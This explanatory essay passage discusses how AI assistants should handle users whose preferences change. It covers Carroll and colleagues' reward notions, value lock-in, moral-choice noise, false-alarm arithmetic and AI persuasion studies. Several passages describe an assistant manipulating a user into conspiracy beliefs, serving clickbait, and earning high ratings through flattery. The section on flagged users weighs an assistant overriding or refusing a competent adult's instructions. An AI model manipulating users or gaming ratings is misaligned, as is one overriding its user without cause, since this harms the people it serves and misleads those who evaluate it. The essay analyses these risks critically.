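Suppose the system maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment, as he judges it at that moment. Doing nothing scores 10 per step. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 at the first step, while he still objects, and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100n − 200 over n steps. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, 20 to 0. Over three, showing him the theories scores higher, 100 to 30, and over ten it leads by 800 to 100. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore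 turn Bob into someone he never wanted to be, though he will be satisfied once he has changed.

Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some influence pays off immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks today and erodes the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of what the system should maximize, and found that each one either permits bad influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Two of their other examples appear in the table. In one, a man longs to be a poet, and the assistant could push him into becoming one, but he would hate the life. In the other, Diana is on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is exercising she is glad it did.

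| Notion | What the system maximizes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, as judged at that moment | It converts Bob if it plans three or more steps ahead |
| Final reward | The whole period, as judged by the person at the end | It converts Bob even in a single step, because only the converted Bob's judgment counts |
| Initial reward | The whole period, as judged by the person at the start | It keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, and pushes the poet into a life he hates |
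| Natural shifts reward | The judgments the person would have had without the system | It still pushes the poet, who would have kept his ambition |
| Constrained real-time reward | Momentary satisfaction, but without altering how the person would have developed | It leaves Diana on the couch |
| Myopic reward | Satisfaction at the next step only | It serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The judgment of one version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the version, and choosing the ambitious poet makes him miserable |
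| ParetoUD | Only outcomes that every version of the person finds at least as good as inaction | It can do nothing for Diana, because her two versions disagree |

Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, but most people would object to converting Bob, while many would approve of nudging Diana. No formula based only on the scores can match both judgments. It would also have to account for what the influence consists of.

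The examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every version of the person's preferences. A real system would have to learn them, which makes the problem harder. Several of the eight notions also need a baseline of what would have happened without the system. Long-term studies give a rough baseline for a population, but nobody can say who a particular user would have become over 30 years without an assistant. Even "doing nothing" is ambiguous for the woman, because it could mean letting her standing gifts continue or making no payments at all.

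The problem already affects chatbots in a mild form. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them, so flattery can earn a high score. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends who change.

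### Which changes an assistant should accept

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that how an assistant should respond to changed preferences depends on how they changed. If Alice asks for fast food because she has learned that her diagnosis was wrong, her new preference is better informed, and the assistant should follow it. But preferences can also drift, as when an interest slowly fades, or change by choice, as when someone practices an art to come to appreciate it. Some people adopt a new way of life that transforms what they care about. In these cases the later preferences are not better informed, so the assistant cannot favor them for that reason.

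Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject averaging over a person's past and present selves, partly because it treats someone as a series of separate moments rather than one person leading a life. They suggest that assistants should instead follow society's standards for a good assistant. Such an assistant would put a user's values ahead of passing requests and let those values grow through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. This is sensible advice for Alice, whose values may not change when she is hungry. It is less helpful for the woman of 60, because her values have changed and the standard doesn't settle whether a promise to her younger self still counts.

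In the workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) instead propose that developers regulate how an assistant influences the development of its user's preferences. They want the preferences to stay coherent, rest on good evidence and be ones the user endorses on reflection, and they want the assistant to leave the user more capable, without manipulation. But someone would still have to judge whether a new conviction rests on good evidence, and people disagree about that when the conviction is religious.

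### How old values could hold people back

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn of the opposite danger, which they call value lock-in. An assistant that knows its user well will tend to suggest what suited them in the past, which may pull them back toward who they used to be. In their mathematical model, the assistant's record of the user's values moves a fraction λ (lambda) of the way toward the user's current values at each step, while the user's values move a fraction α (alpha) of the way back toward the record.

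Suppose a user's values have just shifted and nothing else is affecting them. The user and the record then close the gap between them in the ratio α to λ, so the share of the change that the user loses is

α / (α + λ).

If the pull toward the record (α) is 0.2 and the record's update rate (λ) is 0.1, both invented figures, the user eventually loses two-thirds of the change. If the record updates four times as fast, the loss falls to one-third. Tomašev and colleagues simulated whole populations whose circumstances also changed, and found that strong alignment with an outdated record kept people from adapting in time. The pull is an assumption of the model, and nobody has measured how strong it is in real users.

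Fixing on old values is also open to a philosophical objection. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they cannot appreciate beforehand, so a person's earlier self may be a poor judge of the later one. The woman of 30, for example, had never lived as a believer. R. Derek Black, who left white nationalism at 24, is a stronger case, because an assistant that kept steering Black back to the views of their teens would have done real harm.

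This objection is strongest against an assistant that tries to preserve a user's values in general. It is weaker against one that keeps following a single instruction the user meant to be binding. With a tenth of her money going to the forests, the woman could still pray, move and give away the rest.

### Telling change from noise

An assistant would have to detect that its user had changed before it could weigh old wishes against new ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable people's moral choices are over a few days. Participants repeatedly chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them came up twice in every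 session. The researchers analyzed responses from the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average.

People changed their answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were least consistent when the considerations on each side were evenly balanced. Some came to rely on fewer considerations as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired, but their choices alone cannot show which.

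Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the choices. They compared people who were less consistent than the median, both in their repeated answers and in the overall pattern of their choices, with people who were more consistent on both. The models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the less consistent group, depending on the type of model. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of someone's views cannot predict a careless answer. But in three of four tests, the errors for this group also grew with time since training, which suggests that some of them were changing how they decided.

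The study's five sessions took only about eight days, so it shows little about lasting moral change. Its main lesson for an assistant is that one surprising answer is weak evidence that a user's values have changed. If a user with settled views departs from them at random 10% of the time, an assistant that asks again on another day has only a 1% chance of getting two such answers in a row.

### Most alarms would be false

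Even a good test for large changes would usually be wrong when it raised an alarm, because large changes are rare. Suppose that 1% of an assistant's users have changed greatly, and that a test catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changed greatly | 90 | 10 |
| Not changed greatly | 495 | 9,405 |

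Only 90 of the 585 people the test flags, or about 15%, have changed greatly. An assistant that stopped deferring to everyone it flagged would override more than five people who hadn't changed greatly for each one who had. With ten million users, it would wrongly override 495,000. The false-alarm rate may also be higher than 5%, given how often people contradict themselves and the assistant's memory is wrong.

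The share of correct flags depends heavily on how long the assistant has known its users. By the middle estimate, 0.4% of users have changed greatly after ten years, so about 7% of flags would be correct. After 30 years, 13% have, so about 73% would be correct. The same test could therefore be nearly useless for new users and fairly informative for people who have had the assistant since their youth. Even a correct flag doesn't necessarily mean the assistant should refuse, since competent adults are entitled to change their minds.

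The case for acting on a flag anyway is that a rare mistake can be disastrous. If the woman signs over her savings and regrets it a year later, she may never get the money back. A sudden change in someone's instructions can also be a sign of dementia or pressure from someone else, and the 10 people the test missed would get no protection.

For every changed person it flags, the test also flags 5.5 unchanged people. Pausing at every flag is therefore worthwhile if, on average, it prevents more than 5.5 times as much harm to a changed person as it causes an unchanged one. A week's delay before an irreversible transfer of someone's life savings easily meets that threshold, but a delay before changing a magazine subscription doesn't. A permanent refusal doesn't meet it either, because it harms an unchanged person far more than a week's wait does.

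An assistant could also remind the woman of what she said at 30 and ask whether she wants to cancel it. This would take an unchanged user a few seconds, and a changed user would at least decide knowing what her younger self had wanted. A second test would help too. If its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 77% of the people flagged by both would really have changed. In practice, both tests might rely on the same faulty memory and so make the same error.

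### Assistants may change the rates

All these calculations use rates of change from before people had AI assistants. The Dutch panel on values, for example, ended in 2020. If assistants change their users' views, past rates could be a poor guide to the next 30 years.

Tomašev and colleagues cite three studies that give good evidence that AI can shift opinions, at least in the short run. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found in a randomized experiment that people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their own views on a policy issue. Salvi and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4, given basic facts about its opponents in a debate, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months.

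The conspiracy study is Bob's story in reverse, and many people would welcome that kind of influence. It is also the most relevant of the three to lasting change, because it followed people for months and dealt with deeply held beliefs. But even a large change in one belief may not change a person's basic values, and none of these experiments resembles years of daily conversation with the same assistant. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and today's far more capable models may be more persuasive.

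It isn't clear whether assistants would make large changes more or less common. Persuasion by assistants could add to the ordinary drift in people's values, while value lock-in would slow it. One assistant with a billion users could also push many of them in the same direction, causing a shift in average values that was rare in the older panels. Researchers could test for these effects by repeatedly giving the same values questionnaire, over a decade or more, to people with and without a long-term assistant.
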